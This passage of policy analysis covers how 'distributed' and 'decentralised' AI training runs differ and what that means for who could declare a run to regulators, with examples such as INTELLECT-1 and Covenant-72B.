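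Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "decentralised". Ball uses it for any training across several data centres, and most of Transformer's examples are of that kind. Kryś and colleagues call such training "distributed" if a central organisation coordinates the sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. They call a run "decentralised" only if it uses computing power from a community and has no central coordinator, and they include INTELLECT-1 in that category.

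The distinction matters for the layered design because a distributed run has a company that can declare its sites, keep the records and answer for errors. Most of Transformer's reply also assumes such a company. In a decentralised run, participants may know little about each other, and each owner's total may look ordinary. Even these runs have had organisers so far, so a rule could require the organiser to make the declaration. Prime Intellect launched INTELLECT-1, and Covenant AI helped to develop Covenant-72B. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training protocol was fully decentralised yet, though some developers were aiming for full decentralisation.

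If a training run shared among separate participants succeeds, nobody will be able to declare the whole run, and regulators will have to rely instead on chip records and limits on the size of each participant's hardware. Such a run would still need a great many accelerators. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication methods change how developers can use computing power without reducing how much they need, and that the largest companies can adopt the same methods. They therefore expect those companies to keep their lead.
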